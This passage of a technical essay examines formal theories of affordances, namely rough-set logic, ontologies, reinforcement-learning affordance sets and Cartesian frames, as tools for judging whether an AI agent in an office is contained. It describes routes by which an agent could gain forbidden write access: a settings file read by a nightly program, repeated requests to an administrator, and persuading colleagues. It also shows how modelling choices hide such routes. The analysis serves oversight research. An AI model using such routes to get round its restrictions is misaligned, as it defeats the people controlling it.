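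However, the calculation starts from φ itself, and a company has only test results. If it tests Agent 2 on the nightly program, sees it fail and enters "no" for both agents, its calculated approximation will omit a route that exists. One success puts a whole group of indiscernible agents into the upper approximation, but leaving the group out is justified only if the "no" for every member is correct. Gruszczyński and colleagues assume that the recorded description is correct, so whoever fills in the tables has to make sure that φ is true.

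They also leave tables with uncertain cells for later work, so the theory can handle a missing column but not an unknown value in an existing one. In their tables, an empty cell means that the thing lacks the property. A company that left "can submit forms" blank because nobody had checked would record that the agent cannot submit forms.

The logic also does not represent probability. An administrator who approves one request in fifty either belongs to a triple in φ or does not. The company should include the administrator when making a containment claim, but the table then cannot distinguish this route from one that works every time.

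A missing row is more dangerous than any of these. Suppose nobody in the company knows about the nightly program, so *O* contains only the request form. Then φ and the lower and upper approximations all consist of the same two triples, for Agents 1 and 2 with the form. The bounds agree even though the program is still running, because the gap between them reflects what the columns leave out, not missing rows. Some critics argue that set theory cannot capture affordances at all, partly because it requires someone to fix sets like *O* in advance.

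A new agent raises the same problem. The company could group it with the listed agents that have the same row, but the proof covers only members of *A*. A new agent described exactly like Agent 3 might have a skill that Agent 3 lacks. The theory therefore doesn't meet the third requirement, a rule for updating affordances after a change. It treats φ as a list of triples, and the dunking example shows that the recorded properties need not determine which triples belong on the list.

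Actions that nobody has named are also a problem. *Modelling concepts with affordance relations* (Düntsch, Gruszczyński and Menchón, 2025) defines an action as an affordance together with a label, which can be any string of letters. One example is a relation between cleaning robots, charging stations and building interiors, labelled "dock". Ships docking at piers and spacecraft docking at space stations are different relations with the same label, and the concept of docking is the collection of all of them.

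Unlabelled relations exist in this mathematics too. The office's six triples have 2⁶ = 64 subsets, and any action the three agents might perform with the two objects corresponds to one of them. But someone has to think of an action, such as making the nightly program delete its own log, before anyone can work out which subset it corresponds to. Different actions can also correspond to the same subset. If deleting the log and gaining write access were possible for exactly the same combinations of agent and object, the two affordances would be the same set with different labels.

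Defining φ by its outcome helps. "Gains write access by any means" covers methods nobody has named, as long as they go through a listed object, while "gains write access by writing a settings file" covers only that one method. The testers still have to find the unnamed methods, or show that none exist, before they can fill in the table correctly.

### Affordances gained through other agents

A triple has room for one object, so a route that passes through a colleague and then an administrator fits only if someone lists the two people as a single object. *Agent-Exploitation Affordances* (Dussard, Clodic and Sarthou, 2026) gives a method for building such combined objects, intended for robots that work with people. The method uses an ontology, which in computing is a machine-readable description of things and the relations between them.

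The logic's simplest statements link an agent to an object, for example a robot to a mug that it can grasp. Such a statement holds if the agent's capabilities match the object's dispositions. Some actions need two objects, such as a knife that can cut and a tomato that can be cut. For these, the ontology adds an item called a "dispositional match" that stands for the pair. An agent that can handle both objects has a cutting affordance toward this item.

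The same construction works with people. If a human can cut the tomato, the human and the tomato together form a "cooperative disposition". A robot that can talk to the human then has a cutting affordance toward that combined item, even if it can't use a knife. In the office, an administrator who can change permissions forms such an item with the shared folder, so an agent that can email the administrator has the affordance of gaining access.

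These items can be combined again. In the longest example, a dirty knife needs washing in a dishwasher, and there are three agents, which can all communicate:

- Agent 2 can grasp the knife and use the dishwasher, so it can wash the knife alone.
- Agent 2 can supply the knife while Agent 1 runs the dishwasher.
- Agent 0 can coordinate the other two by asking each to do its part.
- Agent 0 can ask Agent 2 to arrange the work with Agent 1.

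Agent 0 touches neither the knife nor the dishwasher, yet the ontology gives it two ways to get the knife washed.

This scheme comes closer to an updating rule than the tables do. When someone adds an agent or removes a capability, the matching can run again to produce the new set of affordances, including those that depend on chains of requests. As with Papasimeon's tanks, this works only for capabilities and dispositions that a modeller has described.

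The patterns also do not represent whether the other agent will agree. The robot has the affordance if it can communicate with the human, so an administrator who always refuses would still count as a route to access. This error is tolerable for a containment claim because it produces false alarms. More seriously, the scheme does not represent joint actions, such as two agents lifting a table too heavy for either alone. If a permission change needed two people to approve it at the same moment, the patterns would miss that route. Dussard and colleagues had not yet tested the scheme on robots.

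### Data sources that publish what they offer

In the robot scheme, an agent's own knowledge base holds the affordances. *Discoverable Agent Knowledge* (Payne, Tamma and Daga, 2026) proposes that data sources publish them instead. It focuses on knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between named things. Existing standards describe a graph's contents, such as how many facts it holds. The paper proposes adding an "Agentic Affordance Profile", which describes what a particular class of agent can do with the graph for a particular class of task.

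They distinguish an affordance from a signifier, which is a property that a publisher declares for agents to inspect. For example, a count of the facts in a graph is a signifier. Whether a medical agent can use those facts to rule out a dangerous drug combination is an affordance, and it depends on the agent's task and vocabulary as well as on the graph.

The profile has four dimensions. Semantic expressivity covers the kinds of reasoning that the graph's formal schema supports and how much of the data conforms to that schema. Task-relative grounding is the fraction of a task's terms that the schema defines, directly or through other terms. Epistemic trust scope records whether anyone has checked the graph for contradictions, which inferences the graph performs and which of its lists are complete. Discoverability is the fraction of task types for which an agent can tell from the published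 description alone whether the graph is suitable.

In the worked example, a conference chair asks an agent for researchers who have published recently but have never been invited speakers at a major conference. The task uses six terms. The first graph defines only three of them, so its grounding is 0.5 and the agent rejects it. The second graph defines all six, but its publisher has not declared its list of invited speakers complete. If a researcher is missing from that list, the agent can conclude only that the graph has no record of an invitation. The third graph's publisher has declared its list complete, so the agent can conclude that a missing researcher has never been invited, provided the declaration covers the major conferences.

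In logic, an open-world assumption treats a missing entry as unknown, while a closed-world assumption treats it as impossible. Gruszczyński and colleagues make the closed-world assumption, since a triple missing from φ is an impossible action. The difference is central to containment, because a company that searches its records, finds no route to write access and declares the agent contained is also assuming a closed world, usually without stating that its records are complete. The choice of software can introduce the assumption unnoticed. Dussard and colleagues note that a programmer can write their patterns in the ontology language OWL or the programming language Prolog. An OWL system will normally treat a missing route as unknown, whereas a Prolog program will normally treat it as impossible.

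Payne and colleagues' approach suggests remedying this by declaring completeness separately for each kind of item and stating the scope of each declaration. A system administrator could credibly declare a list of the scheduled programs on one server complete, because the operating system keeps track of them, but nobody could do the same for a list of the arguments that might persuade a colleague to help.

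A published profile would be risky as evidence of containment for another reason. Payne and colleagues designed it to help agents find sources they can rely on, so an unfavourable verdict means an agent could not do the task soundly. The conference agent could still use the second graph, produce a list with mistakes and send it out. Similarly, a profile showing that an office's documents don't properly support writing a settings file wouldn't stop an agent from guessing the format correctly.

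The robot scheme can derive its affordances again when an agent's capabilities change, but a profile computed in advance for a class of agent may be out of date as soon as a more capable model joins that class. Payne and colleagues warn that publishers may make inaccurate declarations, by accident or on purpose, and they call for outside certification and ways to detect when a source no longer behaves as declared. They have not yet tested whether agents plan more reliably with these profiles.

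## Affordances in reinforcement learning

Unlike the logic of rough affordances, an MDP includes probabilities. *What can I do here?* (Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) uses those probabilities to define affordances for reinforcement learning agents. The definition was meant to help agents plan faster by considering fewer actions. This aim explains both what the definition does well and why it is risky to use as an account of what an agent can do.

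### Intents and affordance sets

A coffee machine affords making coffee because using it produces coffee, even if the user is about to go to bed and would be better off without any. Khetarpal and colleagues therefore define an action's success separately from its reward. The intent of an action *a* is a function *I*ₐ that gives, for each state *s*, the distribution over next states that the action is meant to produce. They liken intents to empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence its future.

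The definition then compares the intended distribution with the real one, *P*(· | *s*, *a*). It measures the gap by total variation distance:

*d*(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σₓ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|.

This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no outcome in common. An action satisfies its intent to degree ε in state *s* if *d*(*I*ₐ(*s*), *P*(· | *s*, *a*)) ≤ ε. An affordance set is a set of state-action pairs,

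*AF* ⊆ *S* × *A*,

in which every pair satisfies its intent to degree ε. A smaller ε is stricter.

For example, suppose an agent's attempt to save a file works nine times in ten and otherwise changes nothing. If the intent is for the save to always work, the distance is ½(|1 − 0.9| + |0 − 0.1|) = 0.1, so saving the file is in the affordance set at ε = 0.1 but not at ε = 0.05. In general, if the intent is to reach a particular state with certainty and the action reaches it with probability *p*, the distance is 1 − *p*.

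The paper illustrates the definition with a gridworld, a floor plan of square cells in which an agent can step up, down, left or right. A step into a wall leaves the agent where it was. If the intent is any change of position, the affordance set contains every step except those into walls. If the intent is to move left, the set contains only leftward steps from cells with no wall on their left.

The parameter ε specifies how often an attempt has to succeed, which Chemero's relation left open. The definition also depends on both the agent and the environment, but only through *P*, so it is no easier to update than an ordinary MDP when either changes.

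The choice of intent matters as much as the choice of ε. Suppose the maintenance program in the office runs continuously, so that writing a settings file gives the agent write access at once. The intended next state is "file saved, access unchanged", but the actual one is "file saved, access granted". The two have no outcome in common, so the distance between them is 1 and the pair is excluded from the affordance set for every ε below 1. The action is therefore left out because of the side effect the company needed to know about.

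If the program runs only at night, writing the file matches its intent perfectly, so it stays in the set. The set doesn't show what will happen later. Khetarpal and colleagues leave for future work the modelling of long-term side effects that match no intent.

### Two bounds on lost reward

An agent can plan with its intents by using them in place of the true transition probabilities. This gives an "induced" MDP with the same states, actions and rewards as the real one. The paper's value-loss theorem bounds how much reward the agent can lose by following the induced MDP's best policy in the real MDP.

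Write *V*(*s*) for the total reward that the best possible policy can expect from state *s*, and *V*ᵢ(*s*) for the total that the policy planned from intents can expect. Both totals are discounted, meaning that each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1. Let *R*max be the largest reward for a single step, and let ε be the largest value, over all state-action pairs, of the sum of absolute differences between the intended and real probabilities. Then, for every state *s*,

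*V*(*s*) − *V*ᵢ(*s*) ≤ 2εγ*R*max / (1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.9, *R*max = 1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 2 × 0.05 × 0.9 / 0.01 = 9. An agent that earned the maximum reward at every step would collect 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, so an agent could lose nine-tenths of that and still satisfy the bound. The theorem's ε omits the factor of ½ in the total variation distance, so an intent that is off by 0.05 in total variation has ε = 0.1. The bound is then 18, which guarantees nothing. Worst-case bounds are often this loose, and an actual agent may do much better.

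The planning-loss theorem covers an agent that has to learn its model from data and learns it only for pairs in the affordance set. Pairs outside the set "will be considered impossible". With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

[2*R*max / (1 − γ)²] × (2γε + √[ln(2|*AF*||Π| / δ) / 2*n*]).

Here *n* is the amount of data, |*AF*| is the number of pairs in the affordance set, and |Π| is the number of policies that could turn out to be optimal for some model built on those pairs. The term with ε is the loss from inaccurate intents. The square root is the loss from too little data, and it shrinks when the agent has fewer policies to choose from.

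A world with 100 states and four actions in each has 4¹⁰⁰ policies if any combination of actions might be optimal. Pruning to two actions per state leaves 2¹⁰⁰. With δ = 0.05, this reduces the square-root term by about 27%. Without pruning, the same reduction would take almost twice as much data.

The ε in the planning-loss theorem also has to cover every pair, including those the planner has dropped, because that theorem's proof relies on the value-loss theorem. Suppose the office agent earns a reward of 1 per step once it has write access and nothing before then. It can wait or email the administrator, who grants one request in fifty. Waiting matches its intent exactly. If the intent of emailing is certain access, the actual result is at a distance of 0.98 from that intent, so the planner drops emailing. The agent then waits forever and earns nothing, whereas emailing at every step would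 give an expected discounted return of about 1.5 with γ = 0.9.

The intent is perfectly accurate for the one action that remains, so if ε were calculated only from the remaining pairs, the bound on the loss would be zero, given enough data. If ε also covers emailing, it is 1.96 and the bound is over 700, even though no policy could earn more than 10. The theorem is still true, but the bound is too large to rule out a serious loss from the actions that the planner left out.

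### Experiments in gridworlds

Khetarpal and colleagues first tested how much reward an agent loses through pruning when actions are unreliable. The agent started in the bottom left corner of a small grid, with a reward in the top right. Each step had the same probability of failing, and the researchers varied both that probability and ε. When the set included every pair, the agent did about as well as the best policy. The agent generally lost more reward as ε became stricter, but the loss didn't rise steadily, because the remaining intents were also more accurate. When steps never failed, the agent lost no reward at any value of ε.

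Pruning with an affordance set made the agent's planning significantly faster on grids from 7 to 25 cells across, where steps failed half the time. The speedup was especially large on grids more than 15 cells across.

A third experiment used a grid of 19 by 19 cells in which the agent had to learn the transition probabilities from random walks. When it had only 25 to 200 walks, the agent lost the least reward with affordance sets of intermediate size. Large sets left it with poor estimates of too many actions, and small sets excluded actions it needed. With more data, larger sets did better. The best set size therefore depended on how much data the agent had, even though the grid and the agent's physical abilities stayed the same.

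The researchers also trained a small neural network, the affordance network, to predict which actions would complete an intent. The agent moved around a square box with an impassable wall down the middle. A second network learned to predict where each move would lead, using only the moves that completed some intent, and a third learned from all the moves. The researchers then tested a move straight into the wall that was longer than any in the training data. The third network predicted that the agent would pass through the wall. The affordance network ruled the move out, so the second network didn't have to predict where it would lead.

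This worked because a move into a wall has no effect. In an office, an action that completes no intent might still have an effect nobody wanted, and training a model this way would discard the record of it.

### Longer courses of action

Real plans consist of units larger than single steps, which reinforcement learning researchers call options. An option has a set of states where it can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule for when to stop. For example, "drive to the station" is an option made up of many smaller actions, such as turning the wheel.

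Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) extended the theory to options in *Temporally Abstract Partial Models*. They define an option's intent as a distribution over whole trajectories, the sequences of states and actions from start to finish, but expect most useful intents to concern the end point. The affordance set becomes a set of state-option pairs. Options could help with the nightly maintenance program, since one that writes a file and waits until morning would include the change in access, but someone would first have to think of that option.

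The 2021 paper proves versions of both loss theorems. Longer options can give tighter bounds, because the agent makes fewer decisions and the discount shrinks whatever comes after each option. The most general bound includes the number of states as a factor, so in a large world even a slightly inaccurate intent makes the bound too large to be informative.

The experiments used a standard test problem in which a taxi on a five-by-five grid collects a passenger from one of four marked squares and delivers them to another. The problem has 500 states. The researchers supplied 75 trained options: going to any of the 25 squares, picking up a passenger at any of them and dropping one off at any of them. That makes 37,500 state-option pairs. They compared three affordance sets and then had the agent learn one of its own:

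| Affordance set | State-option pairs |
|---|---|
| Everything | 37,500 |
| Picking up and dropping off only | 25,000 |
| Picking up and dropping off at the four marked squares only | 4,000 |
| Learned by the agent | 2,000 |

The set of 4,000 let the agent learn a useful model from much less data, but the set of 25,000 made no significant difference. Restricting the options only at the planning stage, after the agent had learned its model, didn't help either, because the quality of the model determined how often the taxi succeeded.

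The smaller sets leave out every option that only drives to a square, although the taxi can drive to every square. In Gibson's sense, the grid affords driving whether or not there is a passenger to collect. An affordance set chosen this way lists the options worth using for a particular task, so a missing option does not show that the taxi cannot carry it out.

### Affordances from language models

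In the gridworlds and the taxi problem, the researchers specified the intents by hand, which is impractical for something like the web. In *Cracking the Code of Action*, Cherif, Kondrup and colleagues (2025) instead used a model that handles both images and text. Given a few screenshots of a task, the model generated intents such as "click on a tab" and wrote a program that lists the affordable actions on any screenshot of that task. A separate reinforcement learning agent then chose from this list. The program gave actions not on the list a probability of zero, which is called a hard mask.

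The tests used MiniWoB++, a collection of small simulated web pages. An agent there can take four types of mouse action at each of 1,024 screen positions, or 4,096 actions in all. Across 23 tasks, the agent with the list was more than ten times as efficient early in training as the same agent without it. A list written for one task could also help with another. On a task that required clicking two buttons in order, the agent succeeded 3% of the time without a list, 16% with the list written for that task and 24% with a list written for a different task on an identical page.

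The program recalculates its list for each new screenshot, so within one family of web pages this approach has the kind of updating rule a plain MDP lacks, at least when it is the environment that changes.

Cherif and colleagues note that a list with too many actions only slows the agent down, at worst to how it would perform with no list, but a list that leaves out necessary actions makes it fail. As a remedy, they suggest a soft mask, which gives unlisted actions a low probability during training. To measure how much the lists left out, they hand-labelled the affordable actions on five screenshots per task. This is a sensible check on whether the agent can do its job, but it can't detect a hidden affordance, because a click nobody thought to label doesn't count as missing.

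Other designs also use affordances as a hard filter. In *PRISM* (2026), a language-model household agent in simulated homes can apply "open" only to things that have a door or container affordance. This prevents the agent from trying to open a banana, but it would also prevent it from trying to open an openable object that the designers had forgotten to label.

*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) applies the 2020 theory to robots that rearrange blocks on a table. Some affordances hold across many tasks. For example, a robot arm can usually pick up a block with nothing on top of it, whatever the task. The paper calls a set of affordances robust if, for each pair in the set and a task chosen at random, the chance of missing the intent by ζ or more is at most δ.

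There is a proof that if an agent can reliably complete long sequences of tasks using its afforded actions, its policy must contain a fairly accurate model of what those actions do. An outsider could recover that model, which might appeal to someone auditing the agent. But the proof assumes that any state can be reached from any other with nonzero probability under some policy. That includes forbidden states, so any claim that the agent cannot reach them would be false.

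Their analysis of search is more directly useful. Suppose an agent has 100 possible actions and only one sequence of three solves its task. Guessing at random takes 100³, or a million, tries on average. If the affordance set has ten actions and the solution uses only those, guessing from the set takes a thousand tries on average. If the solution needs an action from outside the set, the agent will never find it this way.

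They address this by reserving a small probability for the actions left out. If the agent picks from the ten listed actions 90% of the time and from the other 90 actions 10% of the time, a solution that uses only listed actions takes about 1,400 tries. A solution with one unlisted action takes about 111,000, which is slow but possible. They also give a method that adjusts the reserved probability automatically, with an overhead that grows only in proportion to the length of the sequence.

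In the experiments, a language model both listed the affordances and predicted the results of actions. On a task with three blocks, searching without affordances found no reward within the limit of four simulated searches. With the model's list, the agent found a reward after 2.75 searches on average and finished in five steps. With a correct list written by the researchers, it finished in two steps. In a related stacking task, the researchers gave the agent a perfect simulator and varied the quality of the list. Bad lists still caused what they call "catastrophic failures".

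Language models can also list actions that don't work. *LLM-Guided Task- and Affordance-Level Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes plans for grasping and placing a box that sound sensible but are physically impossible for the robot. Such false affordances waste time, but the robot's failed attempts reveal them. If the list leaves out an action that would work, the robot doesn't try it, so the error isn't corrected in the same way.

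A robot can avoid this problem by ranking actions instead of deleting them. In *Learning Affordances at Inference-Time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Shah, Chen and colleagues, 2025), one model plans and another controls a robot arm. After each attempt, the planner reviews what went wrong. It then ranks instructions that are likely to work first, then ones it hasn't tried, then reworded versions of ones that are unlikely to work. But if a difficult move, such as balancing one can on another, happened to succeed early on, the planner kept returning to it even after several failures.

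### Rare actions and repeated attempts

An action that works 1% of the time is at a distance of 0.99 from an intent of certain success, so any ε below 0.99 leaves it out of the affordance set. But an agent can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ,

the formula behind the forecasts of rare model behaviour in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025). For *p* = 0.01 and *k* = 500, this is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. Software can easily make 500 attempts.

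The full MDP represents this correctly, since the probability of success approaches 1 as the agent keeps trying. In the pruned MDP, the transition doesn't exist, so the probability stays at zero however long the agent has.

The calculation depends on the requests being independent. If "1%" means that one office in a hundred has an administrator who always agrees, 500 requests in the same office are no better than one. Test results for current agents fall between these two cases. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 37.9% of 29 game development tasks at the first attempt. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success, it would have solved about 76% within three attempts. It in fact solved 62.1%, because it succeeded every time on ten tasks and never on eleven others.

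An average success rate can therefore hide very different patterns of success. In *CWE-bench* (2026), a test of how well agents repair security flaws, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had a single-attempt success rate 6.6 percentage points below GPT-6 Astra's. With four attempts at each task, it solved slightly more tasks than GPT-6 Astra, 73.6% against 72.8%. A cut-off based on single attempts could include GPT-6 Astra and exclude DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, even though DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solves slightly more tasks when allowed retries.

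Agents that learn between attempts can also do better than the formula predicts. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, a planner that received no feedback completed almost none of the tasks in five attempts, while the success rate of a planner that reviewed its failures kept rising. Similarly, an office agent whose request is refused can read the reply and write a better request.

Sampling an agent's behaviour has the same weakness as a strict ε. *SynAct* (2026) presents a method for training language-model agents on feedback. The method samples eight runs and keeps a choice only if it occurs in at least two of them. A choice the agent makes 50% of the time has a 96.5% chance of passing this filter, compared with 18.7% for a choice it makes 10% of the time and about 0.3% for one it makes 1% of the time. The filter is reasonable for correcting an agent's habits, but a review of what the agent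 might do would miss most of its rare actions if it used the same filter.

Pruning errs in the wrong direction for safety because it can leave out actions the agent is able to take. A planner that wrongly drops an action loses some reward but often runs faster. If a company treats the affordance set as a list of everything its agent can do, though, a wrongly dropped action is a way out that the company has missed. The upper approximation in the logic of rough affordances errs the other way by keeping every doubtful case. In the reinforcement learning version, a stricter ε shrinks the set and makes the agent appear better contained, even though the agent hasn't changed.

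The company could instead use the definition to find dangerous actions, by treating each forbidden state as an intent for every action and setting ε just below 1. The affordance set would then contain every state-action pair with any chance of leading to a forbidden state in one step, including the 1% action. If no such pair were available in any state that the agent could reach, the agent would be contained. But this is the same reachability calculation that an ordinary MDP allows, and it relies on the same transition probabilities and action space. The theory takes that action space as given, and pruning or ranking its actions cannot add one that the modeller left out.

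## Choosing what counts as the agent and what counts as an action

An MDP starts from a list of actions, and the office agent's list has so far been reading, writing and emailing. Another modeller could describe the same agent as choosing words, changing files on a server or persuading colleagues. Each description produces a different action space, so a route to write access that is obvious in one can be missing from another.

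### Four levels of description

Suppose the agent emails the administrator, asks for write access and gets it. The language model generates a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words), one at a time. The surrounding software parses part of this text as a call to the email tool. A mail server stores the message. The administrator reads it, decides to help and changes a list of permissions on another server.

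Researchers who train agents usually locate the action near the start of this chain. In the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), an action is mainly the tokens the model writes. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) defines the action space as a subset of all the text the model could produce. *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (2025) points out that, on this view, an agent only selects from its own vocabulary, and something else has to translate its text into external actions. The company cares more about the end of the chain.

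| Level | Example of an action | Easy to list | Missing from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Writing the next word | Every possible output | What an output does |
| Tool calls | Sending an email | The tools | What the contents set off |
| Changes to a computer | Editing a permissions list | The settings on a known machine | Who or what prompted the change |
| Effects on people | Persuading the administrator | The outcomes that matter | The ways to bring them about |

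The list of tokens is complete because the model cannot output anything else. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰⁰ texts of 200 tokens, and nothing in the list distinguishes a harmless text from a working settings file.

A list of tools is short enough to discuss in a meeting, but "write a file" is the same entry whether the file holds meeting notes or instructions for the nightly program. The problem is worse for a tool that runs code, since one entry covers everything the code might do. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) splits the action space into text and actions, where text is output that does not directly alter anything outside the agent. Output that has only indirect effects therefore counts as text. If the administrator reads the agent's replies in a chat window, a reply that asks for access is text, although it may be as effective as an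 email.

An operating system can log every change to a permissions list, so the third level is good for detecting the forbidden outcome. However, if the nightly program made the change, the operating system would record it under that program, even if the agent wrote the file that caused it. At the level of people, it is very hard to list the arguments that might lead someone to cause the forbidden outcome, even though the outcome itself is easy to state.

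### Cartesian frames

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a formalism that leaves both the level of description and the boundary of the agent open. A Cartesian frame, as he defined it in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020), has three parts:

*C* = (*A*, *E*, ·).

Here *A* is a set of options for the agent, *E* is a set of possible environments, and *W* is a set of possible worlds. The dot is a function that maps each option *a* and environment *e* to an outcome *a* · *e* in *W*. A small frame can be written as a table with a row for each option, a column for each environment and an outcome in each cell.

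An option can be a plan for a whole week, with each outcome a history of that week. "Write a settings file tonight and wait" can then have its own row, which it didn't have in the MDP with three actions.

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) changes the level of description with a function that maps detailed worlds to coarser ones. In one example, a frame whose outcomes are an apple, an orange or chocolate becomes a frame that records only how much the agent enjoys its snack. The agent enjoys the two fruits equally, so the new frame doesn't distinguish them.

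A coarse outcome can leave the important question open. For example, "settings file saved" covers both histories in which the nightly program obeyed the file and histories in which it ignored it. If the company uses such outcomes in a containment claim, it should count every outcome that leaves the question open as forbidden. This errs toward including too much, as does the upper approximation in the logic of rough affordances.

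### Ensuring, preventing and controlling

Let *S* be a set of outcomes, such as all those in which the agent has write access. Garrabrant's definitions are:

- the agent can ensure *S* if there is an option *a* such that *a* · *e* is in *S* for every environment *e*;
- the agent can prevent *S* if there is an option *a* such that *a* · *e* is outside *S* for every environment *e*;
- the agent controls *S* if it can both ensure and prevent it.

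The smallest useful frame for the office has two options and two environments:

| | Administrator approves requests | Administrator refuses requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for access | Access | No access |
| Don't ask | No access | No access |

The agent cannot ensure access, because neither row has access in both columns. It can prevent access by not asking. Control requires both abilities, so the agent does not control whether it has access. Access is still possible, because it appears in the top left cell.

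That cell is enough to refute a containment claim. If *F* is the forbidden set, containment requires that

*a* · *e* is outside *F* for every *a* in *A* and every *e* in *E*.

The statement that the agent cannot ensure *F* requires much less:

for every *a* in *A*, there is some *e* in *E* for which *a* · *e* is outside *F*.

Suppose there are ten options and ten environments, which gives 100 cells. One safe cell in each row is enough to prevent the agent from ensuring *F*, so the other 90 cells could all be forbidden. Containment requires all 100 cells to be safe.

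Another of Garrabrant's examples shows that adding one column can make the weaker statement true. An agent chooses whether to carry an umbrella, and the weather is rainy or sunny, so the agent controls whether it has an umbrella. If the modeller adds a column in which a meteor hits the earth before the agent is born, the agent loses that control, because no option guarantees an umbrella. Similarly, the company could add a column for a power cut and truthfully report that its agent cannot ensure access, even though the agent would be just as dangerous whenever there was no power cut.

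The ability to prevent *F* isn't reassuring either, because it means only that the agent has at least one harmless option, which it may not take.

### Agents that find out more

An agent's inability to ensure an outcome can also disappear when the agent learns something. Suppose the company does not know which of two descriptions fits its office:

| | Lenient administrator, nightly program off | Strict administrator, nightly program on |
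|---|---|---|
| Ask for access | Access | No access |
| Write a settings file | No access | Access |

The agent cannot ensure access with either row. But if it can read a document that reveals which office it is in, it has a third option: ask in the first office and write the file in the second. That row has access in both columns. This fits Garrabrant's definition of observation, in which an agent can observe whether something is true if, for any two of its options, it has another that matches one of them when the thing is true and the other when it is false.

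A containment claim would still hold after this change, because in each column the new row copies a cell from an existing row and so cannot introduce a forbidden outcome where there was none. This assumes that the frame's outcomes do not record the reading itself. *Functors and Coarse Worlds* explains that what an agent can observe depends on the level of description, since a finer description may record a difference between the new option and the ones it copies.

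The office can't prevent access here either, because both columns contain it. Garrabrant (2020) notes in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* that an agent can never ensure what its environment can prevent. The example shows that the reverse does not hold, because the agent can't ensure access even though the office can't prevent it.

The company needs a column with no access in it, such as the one for a strict administrator with the nightly program off. If the company can guarantee that column, it can delete the others, and the agent is contained in the frame that remains. Garrabrant and colleagues call deleting columns "assuming". The containment result holds only if the program is in fact off.

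### Where "affords" fits

An environment can afford an outcome that the agent cannot ensure. Stairs, for example, afford climbing to a person who might trip. But an outcome that can occur may have nothing to do with the agent. If a meteor will strike whatever the agent chooses, it would be odd to say that the environment affords the agent a meteor strike.

A definition closer to Gibson's usage would hold the environment fixed and require that the agent's choice affect whether the outcome is in *S*. An environment *e* affords the agent an outcome in *S* if *a* · *e* is in *S* for some option *a* and *a*′ · *e* is outside *S* for some other option *a*′. An office whose administrator approves requests then affords the agent access, because the agent gets access if and only if it asks. An office whose administrator refuses requests does not afford access.

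On this definition, an affordance belongs to one column, so a company that is unsure which column describes its office can say only that the office may afford access. Containment requires that no column have the affordance, and also that no column give the agent access whatever it does, perhaps because someone grants it without being asked. The company would want to fix the second problem too, but restricting the agent would not help.

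These definitions treat the outcome in each cell as certain. An administrator who approves one request in fifty is represented by two columns, one for approval and one for refusal, and the frame does not record that refusal is far more likely. Garrabrant and colleagues leave probabilities over environments for later work.

*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (Marks, 2024) applies frames to worlds with several agents and adds a threshold θ. An outcome is "manageable" for an agent if some option brings it about with probability at least θ in every environment. If the administrator decides on each request independently, fifty requests make access manageable at θ = 0.5, and 114 do so at θ = 0.9. The threshold serves a similar purpose to ε in the affordance sets of reinforcement learning.

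But showing that access is not manageable would not establish containment, even for a tiny θ, because it only requires each option to have poor odds in at least one environment. Probabilistic containment requires the chance of *F* to stay below a small limit for every option in every environment.

### Redrawing the boundary

Defining a frame also requires deciding where the agent ends. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries. It cites the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person using a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. In a learning program built on a neural network, the boundary could enclose the whole network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers. This choice can affect important quantities, including which policy is optimal.

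What an agent can ensure also depends on what the modeller counts as the agent. Suppose the modeller moves the administrator in the first office table to the agent's side, without changing anything in the office itself. The new agent is a team with four options, one for each combination of asking or not asking and approving or refusing, and the table has only one column. The team can ensure access by asking and approving, and it can prevent access with any of the other three options, so it controls access.

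The containment result is also unchanged, because the new table has the same four outcomes and one of them is still forbidden. Moving a choice across the boundary rearranges the cells without adding or removing an outcome. The company can therefore check for containment without first deciding whether the retry software or the notes folder is "really" part of the agent, as long as every relevant choice appears on one side of the boundary or the other.

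### Updating a frame

A contained agent also remains contained if it loses a tool and everything else stays the same, because deleting a row or column cannot create a forbidden cell. A new tool adds rows and a new colleague adds columns, and if the old outcomes still hold, the company needs to check only the new cells. This is part of the updating rule that an account of affordances should have, but someone still has to work out what each new cell contains.

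When the company installs a new language model, the level of description matters again, because the action "email" leaves the text of the email open. A Cartesian world model can separate the agent's part in the result from the administrator's. This is a model of an agent with a fixed boundary and four sets: environmental states, observations, internal states and actions. Four maps connect them:

- "observe" gives the agent an observation of the environment;
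- "orient" uses the observation to update the agent's internal state;
- "decide" selects an action from the internal state;
- "execute" gives the environment's next state after the action.

If an action is the exact text of an email, the administrator's response is part of "execute". The response does not depend on which model wrote the email if the administrator judges only the text. Replacing the model changes "orient" and "decide", and replacing the administrator changes "execute".

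A description at the level of text can therefore support containment claims that still hold when the model is replaced. If no email could get access, then no future model could get it by email. The company can't test 10¹⁰⁰⁰ emails, so it would need a reason that covers all of them, such as the administrator having no power to grant access. It would not be enough that the administrator is hard to persuade.

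### Agents inside their environments

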